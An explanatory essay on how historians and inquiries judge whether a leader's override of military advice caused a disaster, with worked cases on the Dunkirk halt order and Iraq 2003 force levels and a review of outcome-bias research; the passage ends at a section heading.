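# Judging whether a leader's override caused a military disaster

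## What is being claimed when an override is blamed for a disaster

In most countries a political leader holds final authority over the armed forces, and professional officers advise on how to use them. Someone with the authority to decide overrides advisers by rejecting or materially changing the course of action they recommended. When a military disaster soon follows an override, historians, official inquiries and auditors have to judge whether the leader was at fault. This is hard because nobody carried out the advisers' plan, so its outcome is unknown.

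The usual verdict on such a case is that "the leader overruled the generals and lost the army". Anyone who says this is reporting what happened and also making three judgments: that the decision was unsound given what the leader knew, that it caused the loss, and that the leader deserves the blame. These judgments rest on different kinds of evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz divided the critic's work along similar lines in *On War* in the 1820s. He distinguished three tasks: establishing doubtful facts, tracing effects to causes, and testing the means a commander used. He placed praise and censure in the third, treating the quality of a decision and the blame for it as one topic. Override cases require separate judgments of the two, because several people usually contributed to the decision and did not all know the same things.

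### An invented case

An army holds a town on the east bank of a wide river. On 3 March the general staff advises the leader to withdraw it over the two remaining bridges and defend the west bank, which would mean giving up the town and most of the heavy guns. The leader refuses and orders the army to hold. On 6 March enemy armour seizes both bridges. By 9 March the enemy has encircled the army, which surrenders two weeks later.

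The staff's recommendation is the course of action it proposed to the leader, here withdrawal behind the river. Once the leader overrides the recommendation, withdrawal becomes the rejected plan, which nobody carries out. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as "if the army had withdrawn on 3 March, it would have escaped".

In *Introductory Essay*, which opens a volume of studies of Second World War command decisions, Kent Roberts Greenfield writes that the phrase "command decision" implies an objective or mission, a calculation of risk, the exercise of authority, personal responsibility, and a decisive influence on events. An override has most of these, plus a recommendation that the leader declined. The definition of an override has to leave out decisive influence, because the parties disagree about whether the order to hold had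 it.

A leader overrides advisers by deciding against their advice, not merely by disagreeing with them. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt sounded out his military advisers on an invasion of French North Africa. *The Decision To Invade North Africa (TORCH)*, by the US Army historian Leo Meyer, describes strong dissent from Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, who wanted to build up forces in Britain for an attack across the English Channel. Roosevelt held back, so he had not yet overridden anyone. He overrode them at the end of July, when he told his chiefs that the North African operation, code-named TORCH, was now the principal objective. Leaders occasionally put their refusals in writing. The National Archives' *Roosevelt, Commander in Chief* (2022) reproduces a note in which Roosevelt listed his objections to a proposal, including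 that it did not help Russia or the Near East, and disapproved it, signing as "Roosevelt C in C".

The historian Eric Rauchway (2023) points out in *Mistakes and counterfactuals* that calling a decision a mistake implies a counterfactual, and that whoever does so should name the moment when the other path was open. His example is the common claim that invading the Soviet Union was Hitler's greatest mistake. It presupposes that someone could have talked Hitler out of the invasion, although conquest in the East was a central purpose of his regime. In the river case, the army could have withdrawn over the bridges from 3 March until the enemy took them on 6 March. If its commander asks on 10 March for permission to break out and the leader refuses again, that is a separate override with its own rejected plan, and an inquiry that treats the two as one will misjudge both.

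### Two possible outcomes and one observation

Statisticians write Y(hold) for what happens to the army if it holds and Y(withdraw) for what happens to it if it withdraws, and they call both potential outcomes. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), a statistics paper, treats both as existing even before anyone has made the choice. The choice determines which one we observe.

| Plan | Its possible outcome | Did anyone carry it out? | What an investigator can observe |
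|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the town | Y(hold) | Yes | Army lost |
| Withdraw behind the river | Y(withdraw) | No | Nothing |

Whether an override caused a disaster depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the act. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains this test with a man who fell ill after a vaccination. The vaccine caused his illness if and only if he would have stayed well without it. In the river example, the order to hold caused the loss if Y(withdraw), the outcome of withdrawing, is "army saved". It did not cause the loss if Y(withdraw) is "army lost", because the army was then doomed under either plan. Everything that was observed fits both possibilities. Dawid and Murtas (2014) point out in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* that only one of the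 potential responses can be observed for any one individual, and an army encircled in a particular March counts as one individual. The best available answer is therefore the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the disaster that followed the override would not have occurred without it.

General military knowledge can help answer whether an override caused a disaster, but it can't settle the question. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes predicting what an intervention will do from judging whether an earlier act caused an outcome that has already occurred, two problems that people easily confuse. A staff college might predict quite well, from many battles and exercises, what tends to happen to armies that stand with a river at their backs. It still would not know whether standing caused this army's defeat, since some armies that stand and are defeated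 would also have been defeated if they had retreated.

Before anyone can estimate Y(withdraw), they have to say which plan they mean, and real disputes often go wrong here, as the one over TORCH does. Joseph Persico argued on HistoryNet that if Roosevelt had sided with his own chiefs over North Africa, Sicily and Italy, victory in Europe would almost certainly have come at least a year sooner. Christopher Klein reports on History.com that many historians think the cross-Channel invasion the chiefs urged for 1942 would probably have failed. These claims concern different plans, although they seem to conflict. The American proposals included SLEDGEHAMMER, a limited beachhead in France in the autumn of 1942, and ROUNDUP, an assault in the spring of 1943 that would put forty-eight divisions on the continent by September. Meyer thinks the shortage of landing craft and other resources was reason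 enough to reject SLEDGEHAMMER. For him the open question is whether TORCH was worth the loss of a possible invasion in 1943, and he concludes that "whose strategy was the sounder will never be known."

The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, whose *Strategy and Compromise* is the subject of American Heritage's *Mistakes Of Strategy*, objected that proofs of strategic error usually assume the enemy would have done the same thing whatever one's own side did. If the enemy had seen the army pull back over the bridges on 4 March, it might well not have been where it actually was on 6 March.

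The staff also doesn't always choose the outcome that matters. So far Y has had two values, army lost and army saved, which is how a general staff might score the case. A leader may care about something else, such as whether an ally stays in the war if the town falls. In Meyer's account, Roosevelt's reasons for TORCH were as much political as military. He wanted the American people to feel that they were at war. War on the Rocks' *Operation Torch at 75* (2017) adds that he was concerned about the domestic political effect of delaying an invasion past the November congressional elections. A critic may think poorly of that last motive, but showing that the staff's forecast was right rebuts only a leader who thought the forecast wrong, not one who accepted it and weighed the results differently.

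### How the three judgments come apart

With small changes to the river case, the leader's override can be sound and still cause the loss of the army. Suppose that a relief corps was two days' march from the town, that the leader knew this but the staff did not when it wrote its advice, and that enemy aircraft were attacking every column on the roads to the bridges. Holding was then the better bet. But a sudden thaw with low cloud stopped the relief corps in the mud and grounded the enemy's aircraft. The army was lost, though it could have crossed the river unharmed if the leader had followed the staff's advice.

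Now suppose the leader never opened the staff's paper and ordered the army to hold because the town bears his name. Neither headquarters knew that an enemy tank corps had already crossed upstream and blocked the roads on the west bank, where it would have destroyed the army on the march. The override was completely unsound, but it made no difference to the army's fate. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines blame so that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if a better action would have affected that outcome. In one of its examples, five people die whatever the agent does and a sixth dies only because of his choice, so he bears some blame for the sixth death but none for the other five. On this view the leader is not to blame for losing the army, but he is to blame for losing the patients of a field hospital whom an earlier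 order could have got out. He was still reckless, and a state may have good reason to remove a reckless leader even when his recklessness happened to do little harm.

A third version concerns what the leader could know. The head of intelligence learns that two fresh tank divisions are approaching but, afraid of the leader's reaction, keeps the report in his desk. From the information he has, the leader reasonably judges that the army can hold, and he orders it to stay. His order caused the disaster, because the army would have escaped if it had withdrawn. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Halpern, describes a similar case in which a doctor's treatment kills a patient. The doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, so perhaps nobody should blame him. The paper adds that in legal argument, what the doctor should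 have known may matter more than what he did know. If the leader had dismissed the last two officers who brought him bad news, he helped cause his own ignorance, and it does not clear him of blame.

The same version shows why "sound on what was known" is incomplete without saying who knew it. The order looked reasonable to the leader, but it must have looked like madness to the intelligence chief. James Jay Carafano (2021), in *Memorial Day Questions*, also distinguishes asking whether a leader made the best decision at the time from asking how to make better decisions in future. The first question must be answered using only the information the leader had, while the second can also draw on what came out afterwards. An army can therefore teach its cadets that the order to hold was wrong without blaming the person who gave it.

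Clausewitz also held that nobody may fairly condemn a means until they have pointed out a better one. He complained that critics name an alternative without demonstrating that it was better, so the argument never ends. When a leader overrides the staff, the rejected plan supplies an alternative, but a critic still has to show that it was better. It may have been worse than the leader's plan, and there may have been a third course that neither side proposed, such as sending the heavy guns back over the river while the infantry held the town.

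### Overrides that came before a victory

If the enemy in the river case does run out of fuel, the army keeps the town and the newspapers praise the leader's nerve. Y(hold) is now "army saved", but Y(withdraw) is still unobserved, and the army might have been just as safe on the west bank. The victory doesn't make the order sound, or make it the cause of the army's survival.

Clausewitz thought that critics who praise a commander's decision, like those who blame it, must compare it with the alternatives. In July 1796 Bonaparte, the most admired general of the age, raised the siege of Mantua, marched out against an Austrian relieving army and beat it, and critics had nothing but admiration. Clausewitz pointed out that Bonaparte had to abandon his siege guns, and that the town, which was about to fall, held out for another six months. He thought that 40,000 French infantry behind fortified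 lines would have had little to fear from 50,000 Austrians. Nobody had compared the two courses, because such lines had gone out of fashion. He may have been wrong about the lines, but he was right that critics should have made the comparison.

Modern overrides that end well are also neglected. Persico remarks that after a triumph, few people are inclined to question the decisions that led to it. In July 1944 General Omar Bradley had heavy bombers attack the German lines in Normandy to open a way out for his troops. According to Carafano, the Army Air Forces had warned him that bombing as close to American positions as he insisted would inevitably cause casualties among his own men. The bombs killed over 100 Americans and wounded 500. People remember the operation, COBRA, as a success, and rarely as a case in which a commander set aside a specialist warning that proved correct. Bradley's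 decision may well have been justified despite these losses, but judging that would take the same work as judging an override that ended in disaster.

There is some experimental evidence that reviewing successes helps. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) followed two companies of Israeli soldiers through a land navigation course. After each day's exercise, one company reviewed only its failures and the other reviewed both its failures and its successes. The second company's performance improved significantly more. At first, soldiers in both companies gave richer explanations of their failures than of their successes, but this gap gradually closed during the course. The army refused to allow a group with no reviews or one that reviewed only successes, so the study compares just these two approaches. Navigation exercises also give quick and clear results, unlike grand strategy.

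Investigators cannot learn whether overriding is dangerous by studying only the overrides that preceded defeats. They also need the overrides that preceded victories and the occasions on which a leader took the staff's advice and lost anyway. Those last cases are easy to miss because nothing marks them as decisions. Maurice Matloff observes in *The Limits of Tradition* that writers have made much of how often Roosevelt overruled his staff, although there were hundreds of military decisions in which he did not interfere.

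### The order of work

An investigator first establishes what the advisers recommended, who refused it, and when, and then judges whether the decision was sound given the information available at the time. It helps to write that judgment down before studying the outcome closely, because people who know that a decision ended badly tend to rate it worse (outcome bias). Clausewitz wanted critics to leave out everything the commander could not have known, "and above all, the result", but he doubted that anyone could do so completely.

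The investigator then judges causation by describing the rejected plan in enough detail to show what carrying it out would have involved, gathering the available evidence on how it would have gone, and estimating the probability that the override caused the disaster. The investigator considers blame after that, because it depends on all the earlier findings and on questions that no reconstruction of the battle can settle, such as whether the leader had the right to overrule the staff at all. Judging many overrides together, including those in which an officer rejects an AI system's recommendation, requires having done this work for each case, or at least having kept the records needed to do it.

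## Establishing who overruled whom

An investigator starts with records written before the outcome was known, such as war diaries (the running logs in which headquarters enter their orders and reports), timed orders, minutes, notes by people who were in the room, and advisers' written dissents. Their writers had less reason to arrange the facts around the result. Memoirs and post-war interviews are still worth reading because they point to documents and preserve things nobody wrote down at the time, but they should carry less weight than the earlier records.

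Once the papers are in chronological order, the investigator can ask whether the advisers gave one recommendation or several, and whether the leader replaced an order, altered it, delayed it or only confirmed one that someone else had already given. It also matters what the commander would have done if the leader had not intervened. These questions were easy to answer in the invented river case, which had one staff, one paper and one refusal, but they are much harder to answer for the German high command in May 1940.

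### The halt before Dunkirk

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Army Group A, under Colonel-General Gerd von Rundstedt, drove its tanks through the Ardennes to the Channel and cut off the British Expeditionary Force and the French troops beside it. Army Group B, under Colonel-General Fedor von Bock, pressed them from the east. By 23 May, according to Defence-in-Depth's *The Dunkirk evacuation and the German halt order* (2016), the Germans were closer to Dunkirk than most of the British force. Then the tanks stopped for about three days, and 338,226 Allied troops escaped by sea. In the popular version, Hitler halted the tanks over his generals' protests.

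Both army groups answered to the army high command, or OKH, where General Walther von Brauchitsch was commander-in-chief and General Franz Halder his chief of staff. Hitler had a separate armed forces staff, the OKW, whose operations chief, Alfred Jodl, kept notes. The sequence of events below comes from the chapter *Fighting on Two Fronts* and the supplement *The Planning and Conduct of the German Campaign* in the British official history, which quotes captured German papers.

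| When | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May, about 6 p.m. | Rundstedt orders the Fourth Army, which contains his tanks, to halt in the main next day and close up to the canals south-west of Dunkirk | Fourth Army war diary, entry timed 6.10 p.m. |
| By the morning of 24 May | Brauchitsch orders the encircling attacks to go on without pause and transfers the Fourth Army to Bock from 8 p.m. Halder lets the order go out without his signature | Halder's diary |
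| 24 May, about 11.30 a.m. | Hitler visits Rundstedt, approves the halt and cancels the transfer | Jodl's notes |
| 24 May, after the visit | Rundstedt issues a directive that "by the Führer's orders" the tanks will not pass the canal line | The directive |
| 25 May, very early | OKH authorises an advance over the canals. Rundstedt's headquarters does not pass this on to the Fourth Army | A note written across the order |
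| 25 May, morning | Brauchitsch asks Hitler to let the tanks advance. Hitler is against it but leaves the decision to Rundstedt, who declines | Jodl's notes |
| 26 May, morning | Hitler authorises the advance, which resumes on 27 May | Jodl's notes |

Rundstedt had ordered the halt some eighteen hours before Hitler arrived. The suggestion seems to have come from a subordinate, General Günther von Kluge of the Fourth Army, who had told Rundstedt that the troops "would be glad if they could close up tomorrow". Hitler overrode nobody at Army Group A when he confirmed the halt.

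The best single piece of evidence about Rundstedt's own wishes is the note on the OKH order of 25 May. His operations officer, Günther Blumentritt, wrote that, on Rundstedt's instructions, he had not passed the order to the Fourth Army because Hitler had delegated control to the army group. Rundstedt had permission to advance and chose not to. He had also told Hitler that he would not feel secure on his southern flank before 26 May. On the 26th he went forward to see Kluge about resuming the advance, and while there he learnt by telephone that Hitler had already authorised it. Rundstedt would probably have halted for about as long even if Hitler had never visited him and nobody had taken the Fourth Army from him.

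Brauchitsch, by contrast, wanted the attacks to continue and had issued an order to that effect. Hitler cancelled the transfer without waiting to hear his views, which was clearly an override. Whether the refusal on 25 May was also an override is more arguable. The official history treats the continued halt as Rundstedt's decision because Hitler had left it to him. But Hitler had stated his own view before leaving the choice to a subordinate he knew agreed with him, so Brauchitsch did not get the order he had asked for.

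The documents show that Hitler sided with Rundstedt, who commanded the tanks, against the head of the army, whereas in the popular version he overruled Rundstedt. So the answer to "what would have happened if Hitler had left them alone" depends on who "they" are. Without Hitler's visit on 24 May, the Fourth Army would have passed to Bock at eight that evening, and Rundstedt's caution would no longer have mattered. But Bock might not have sent the tanks on, since he was more interested at the time in splitting the Belgian army from the British.

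### The diaries against the memoirs

Rundstedt told a different story after the war. Milton Shulman's *Defeat in the West*, first published in 1947 and excerpted in *Hitler's Role at Dunkirk* (2017), quotes him as saying that he would not have let the English off so lightly, "but my hands were tied by direct orders from Hitler himself". General Heinz Guderian, who led one of the armoured corps, gave a section of his memoirs, *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* (Guderian 1960, first published in 1950), a heading that translates as "Hitler's fateful halt order". Yet the official history notes that in 1940, once Guderian had seen the position at Dunkirk up close, he did not think tanks should attack it. That view concerned Dunkirk rather than the halt at the canals, but it fits poorly with the heading.

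Some of those who blamed Hitler were sincere. Divisional commanders who were straining to get forward received a directive that began "by the Führer's orders", and their war diaries are full of disappointment at it. They could not have known that Rundstedt had given the order first. *Fighting on Two Fronts* suggests that Rundstedt used the phrase deliberately, because he needed Hitler's name to get his way against OKH. This is plausible, but it is an inference about motive. The phrase was in any case weak evidence that an order came from Hitler, since in this campaign the OKW mostly took OKH decisions and presented them as the Führer's.

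A record made at the time can mislead, so the investigator has to ask what its writer was in a position to know. A division's diary is good evidence of which orders reached the division but poor evidence of who decided on them. Jodl attended the meeting of 24 May and wrote that Hitler was "very happy" about the army group's measures, which fitted his own ideas. Halder, who was not there, wrote that Hitler's direct orders would stop the left wing completely, and left out Rundstedt's part.

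Halder's diary needs care for another reason. The historian Megargee warns in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that Halder edited it heavily after the war. According to the online archive catalogue AIM25, prosecutors at Nuremberg used it as an exhibit, and the translators reviewed their version with Halder "for continuity" before publication. The official history, however, considers his notes from the time likely to be accurate if not unbiased. A sensible compromise is to look for a second document wherever Halder is the only witness. For example, his claim that he withheld his signature from the transfer order should be easy to check against a surviving copy.

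The official history also argues from silence, because the diaries contain no hint that Rundstedt was unhappy with Hitler's part in the halt. This argument works only if Rundstedt would have put his objections in writing, which he usually did. When he disliked the plan for the campaign, he wrote Brauchitsch two letters in one day in October 1939, another in November, and a long memorandum after the directive of 28 December. But those complaints were about Brauchitsch's plan, and an officer might be slower to put a complaint about Hitler into an official diary. The silence is decent evidence, but the unforwarded order of 25 May is much better.

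### Competing accounts of the motive

Historians who accept this sequence still disagree about the reasons. One old explanation is that Hitler let the British go as a "golden bridge" to a negotiated peace. Defence-in-Depth traces this explanation to Hitler, who needed to explain a missed victory, then to surviving generals who were glad to blame him after his death, and to the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, who believed them too readily. The theory is weak because only Army Group A paused, and even it went on to take Boulogne and Calais, while Bock's armies and the air force kept attacking. Holding a quarter of a million prisoners would also have given Hitler far more leverage in negotiations than letting them return to England.

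Defence-in-Depth favours caution as the explanation for the halt. Many senior German officers had worried from the start that the tanks would outrun their infantry and supplies, and a small British counter-attack near Arras on 21 May alarmed them further. The historian Robert Citino takes a similar view in his interview with Rees, *How crucial was the decision made by the Germans not to advance*. He says that Rundstedt gave the first halt order, and that Hitler, the staff and some of the field commanders were all hesitant.

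An interview in the Star Tribune's *Why did the Germans hold off at Dunkirk* instead explains the halt order as Hitler's attempt to reassert control. In this account, he found that commanders were making the most important decisions without telling him, and that Rundstedt, whom he respected most, was being pushed aside. The account also has Halder taking the tanks away from Rundstedt. But Halder's diary, unless he later revised it in his own favor, shows that Brauchitsch gave that order and Halder thought it a mistake.

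The two readings are fairly easy to reconcile because they explain different acts. Caution explains Rundstedt's halt and Hitler's approval of it. Wounded authority helps explain the cancelled transfer. Jodl noted that Hitler learned of the transfer "to his surprise", was very much displeased, and thought it a mistake on psychological as well as military grounds. According to the official history, nobody can determine how far Hitler backed Rundstedt for military reasons and how far for political ones.

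The official history goes further and maintains that neither Hitler's orders nor anyone else's "allowed" the escape. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for the sequence of orders. Timed documents show who ordered what, but the claim that the orders made little difference depends on an estimate of how Brauchitsch's plan would have gone, which the same work admits is speculation.

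### The size of the force for Iraq in 2003

At Dunkirk, the commander had reached the same view before the leader did. In the American dispute over Iraq, the commander agreed after a long process, so it is much harder to say whether anyone overrode him.

US Central Command's existing plan for war with Iraq dated from 1998 and called for roughly 400,000 to 500,000 troops; published accounts differ on the figure. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld thought this was far too many, and from late 2001 he pressed General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, for a smaller force that could start sooner. Franks revised the plan repeatedly over the next year and invaded in March 2003 with about 150,000 ground troops and more on the way. Baghdad fell in three weeks. The disaster critics have in mind came afterwards, when there were too few soldiers to keep order during the looting and then the insurgency.

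On 25 February 2003, shortly before the invasion, Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how large a force the occupation would need. Shinseki first said that he would have to rely on the combatant commander for exact numbers. When Levin asked for a range, he answered "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told another committee that this estimate was wildly off the mark. Wolfowitz contradicted Shinseki in public but did not override him, though people often describe the exchange as the moment when the administration overruled the military. Shinseki was not in the chain of command for the war, and he was estimating troop numbers for the occupation rather than the invasion. He gave that estimate in answer to a question at a hearing, not as part of a recommended plan that someone then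 rejected.

The 1998 plan probably isn't the rejected advice either, because Franks had inherited it and agreed with Rumsfeld that it was out of date. The remaining candidates are Franks's own drafts. If he submitted a version with a larger force and Rumsfeld sent it back, Rumsfeld overrode that version, even if Franks later agreed to a smaller one. If Franks came to believe in the smaller force, perhaps because a few hundred Americans with air power and local allies had just brought down the Taliban in Afghanistan, nobody overrode him. Between these two cases, he may never have proposed the number he privately wanted because he knew Rumsfeld would reject it. The final plan would look the same in all three cases.

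An inquiry would have to compare the dated drafts of the plan to see whether troop numbers fell after new intelligence and changes in the mission, or only after meetings with Rumsfeld. It would also need the estimates that Franks's own planners gave him. Franks has always maintained, in his memoirs and elsewhere, that the plan was his. This deserves some weight, because by the time he published them in 2004 the occupation was going badly and he had little to gain by claiming the plan. But he may also have been reluctant, as most generals would be, to admit that a civilian wore him down.

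Smaller decisions within the dispute may be easier to judge. In April 2003 Washington cancelled the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division, which the plan had listed as a follow-on force. By most accounts Rumsfeld raised the idea, Franks went along with it, and Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, was unhappy. Because the date, the division and a commander who wanted it are known, an investigator can ask what the division would have done in Baghdad that summer. The broader claim that Rumsfeld overruled the generals on troop numbers is too vague for that. Franks's agreement still makes it harder to say that he was overruled, as does the endorsement of the 1941 British expedition to Greece by the commanders on the spot.

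### How this step goes wrong

Memoirs written after a defeat usually shift the blame to someone who can't reply. Megargee, writing about the later war in the Soviet Union, says that Hitler's intrusions were "never quite so absolute nor so counterproductive as his generals claimed". Some of these claims are true, though. When Hitler turned his armies towards Kiev in August 1941, he did overrule Halder and other generals, who wanted to go for Moscow. But Megargee finds that the generals broadly agreed with Hitler on most of the large questions of that campaign, and shared his belief that the Soviet state would collapse after one good blow.

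Advisers sometimes shape their advice to please a leader, and the file then shows him approving exactly what his staff proposed. Over the winter of 1939–40 Brauchitsch resisted Rundstedt's proposal to put the main weight of the attack on France in the south, and refused to pass Rundstedt's memorandum on to Hitler. In February he learned that Hitler was dissatisfied with the existing plan, and within days he and Halder proposed shifting the weight south. Their final plan went further than Rundstedt had dared to ask. According to the official history, war games had also been changing Brauchitsch's mind, so this may not have been flattery. An investigator should at least find out whether the advice changed before or after the adviser heard what the leader wanted, and whether anyone kept other advice from reaching the leader.

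People also remember divided staffs as united. The official history counts four opinions among the four soldiers most concerned with the Dunkirk halt: Brauchitsch, Halder, Rundstedt and Bock. The generals were also divided at a meeting without Hitler in November 1941, when Halder met the chiefs of staff of the eastern armies at Orsha and pressed for a further long advance. The representatives of Army Groups North and South wanted to stop at once and dig in, while those of Army Group Centre thought they could try for Moscow and nothing more. A later writer who attributes a view to "the generals" at such a moment leaves some of them out. If the staff was divided, the leader may have chosen between recommendations, and the investigator should name the one he turned down and the people who backed it.

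### A statement that others can test

What the later steps need is a short statement of who decided, when, whose recommendation the decision set aside and who agreed with it, with the evidence and the gaps marked. For Dunkirk it might read:

At about 11.30 a.m. on 24 May 1940, at Army Group A's headquarters, Hitler cancelled an order by Brauchitsch, the commander-in-chief of the army, without first hearing from him. The order was part of the rejected plan, which was to continue the encircling attacks without pause, and would have put the Fourth Army and its tanks under Bock from 8 p.m. that day. Rundstedt, who commanded the tanks, opposed the transfer, and so did Halder, Brauchitsch's chief of staff. Hitler also approved a halt that Rundstedt had ordered the previous evening. On 25 May Brauchitsch asked for the tanks to advance. Hitler opposed this but left the decision to Rundstedt, who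 declined. Jodl's notes, the Fourth Army's war diary and the annotated OKH order support this account, but Rundstedt's post-war statement contradicts it. We don't know whether Bock would have sent the tanks across the canals on the night of 24 May or the following day.

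## Judging the decision by what was known at the time

On 24 May 1940 Hitler did not know how many Allied soldiers would escape from Dunkirk. The British did not know either. When the evacuation began two days later, the Admiralty hoped to rescue about 45,000, less than a seventh of the eventual total. To judge whether Hitler was right to cancel Brauchitsch's order, an investigator has to set that total aside and ask how the choice looked that morning, when the southern flank was open, many tanks needed repair and the British had counter-attacked only three days earlier. But the investigator still knows the total, and psychologists have measured how much such knowledge distorts people's judgment of decisions.

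### Two biases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once you know the result, that it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asking how probable various endings were. Some readers were told the ending first and had to guess what probabilities uninformed readers would give. They overestimated the probability that uninformed readers would give to the ending they had been told.

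Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, which the decider could not have known. Suppose that in the river case the staff's paper gave a 40% chance of losing the bridges within a week. A critic with hindsight bias reads the file after the surrender and insists that anyone could have seen the chance was more like 80%. A critic with outcome bias accepts the 40% but still thinks worse of the order to hold because the army surrendered. An investigator can correct the first critic by producing the forecast, but not the second, who already accepts it.

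In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by keeping the odds the same and varying the outcome. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The man survives in one version and dies in another. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

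Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, but they had also rated the successes higher.

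The students might have suspected that a real physician would know more than the questionnaire told them. So in another experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where raters knew everything relevant. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave him 7.5 if he gambled and won and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. When he took the safe $200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost but only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a critic who comes to believe that a rejected military plan would have worked will probably think worse of the reasoning of the leader who overrode it, although the leader could not have known that either. This is another reason to judge the decision before estimating what the rejected plan would have achieved.

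Outcome bias can even lead people to prefer the worse reasoner. In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Some students read that the first draw had won, and others that it had lost. Switching makes sense after a loss, since a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, but not after a win. Yet of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

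For *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant saw only one outcome, as people usually do outside a laboratory.

| Who decided | Ending | Mean rating, Baron and Hershey | Mean rating, Aiyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Operation succeeded | 0.85 | 1.81 |
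| Physician | Operation failed | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Operation succeeded | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Operation failed | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The gaps in the newer study were 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. These are large for a psychology experiment, but the study tested only one scenario. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they too rated the success higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought that it should count, whereas seven of the eight students in 1988 said it should not. So part of the effect may come from people meaning something different by a good decision, rather than failing to apply their own standard. An inquiry should at least tell its members which question they are answering. The study also had no group that read the case without an ending, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings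 or failure lowered them.

### Officers and doctors as judges

The way members of the public rate a surgeon may not be a good guide to how professionals judge each other. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers of the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The man in the case either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation properly called for, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and the decision-making behind them better, and they thought more highly of the men who made them. Their ideas of what someone in that role should do also affected the ratings and, together with the result, determined how much reward or punishment they wanted to give.

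Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, followed this up with six versions of two cases, again with Israeli officers, and found that failure affected the ratings more than success did. They also expected the outcome to matter most where accepted norms conflict and least where the norms are clear. Overrides involve such a conflict, between the leader's right to decide and the expectation that leaders listen to experts. But Lipshitz and Barak confirmed this pattern only for what the officers said they would do themselves after reading what had happened, so there is little evidence that outcomes affect judgments of overrides more than judgments of other decisions.

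The test closest to a real inquiry concerns an air strike near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. In September 2009, two fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen from NATO forces got stuck on a river bank, and local people came to siphon off the fuel. German officers called in an American jet, which bombed the trucks. Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, reports that up to 142 people died, most of them civilians, and that the German federal prosecutor cleared the officers because neither had known civilians were there.

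Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, modelled one of their three scenarios on this strike. They told some participants that no civilians had died and others that civilians had, and asked whether the attack was lawful. The law allows investigators to consider only information available at the time, so the answers should have been the same, but the reported outcome affected them in all four groups. According to Furze, Israeli students with field combat experience were the least affected, followed by Australian Defence Force officers, who were less affected than students in Melbourne and Israeli students without field experience.

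Levy takes this to mean that experience helps people handle their biases. That may be right, but the students were not randomly assigned to combat. Former soldiers may also be more willing to call an attack lawful whatever its outcome, which would shrink the gap between judgments of the two outcomes even if their reasoning were no better. Still, the finding is a modest reason to put people with field experience on a panel.

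Doctors do no better when they judge colleagues. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They had 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The reviewers read summaries rather than complete records, so they may have inferred from a permanent injury that something had gone wrong that the summary left out. That inference would be reasonable up to a point, unlike any the roulette raters could have made, and it makes the 31-point drop harder to interpret.

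Not every survey finds the effect. When community doctors reviewed malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome barely altered how many would have sent the patient to a specialist, whereas changing the symptoms altered it a great deal. These doctors said what they would have done themselves rather than grading someone else, and that may be the better question. It doesn't fully prevent the effect, though, since the Israeli officers' own choices did shift with the outcome where norms conflicted.

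### Rules that exclude hindsight

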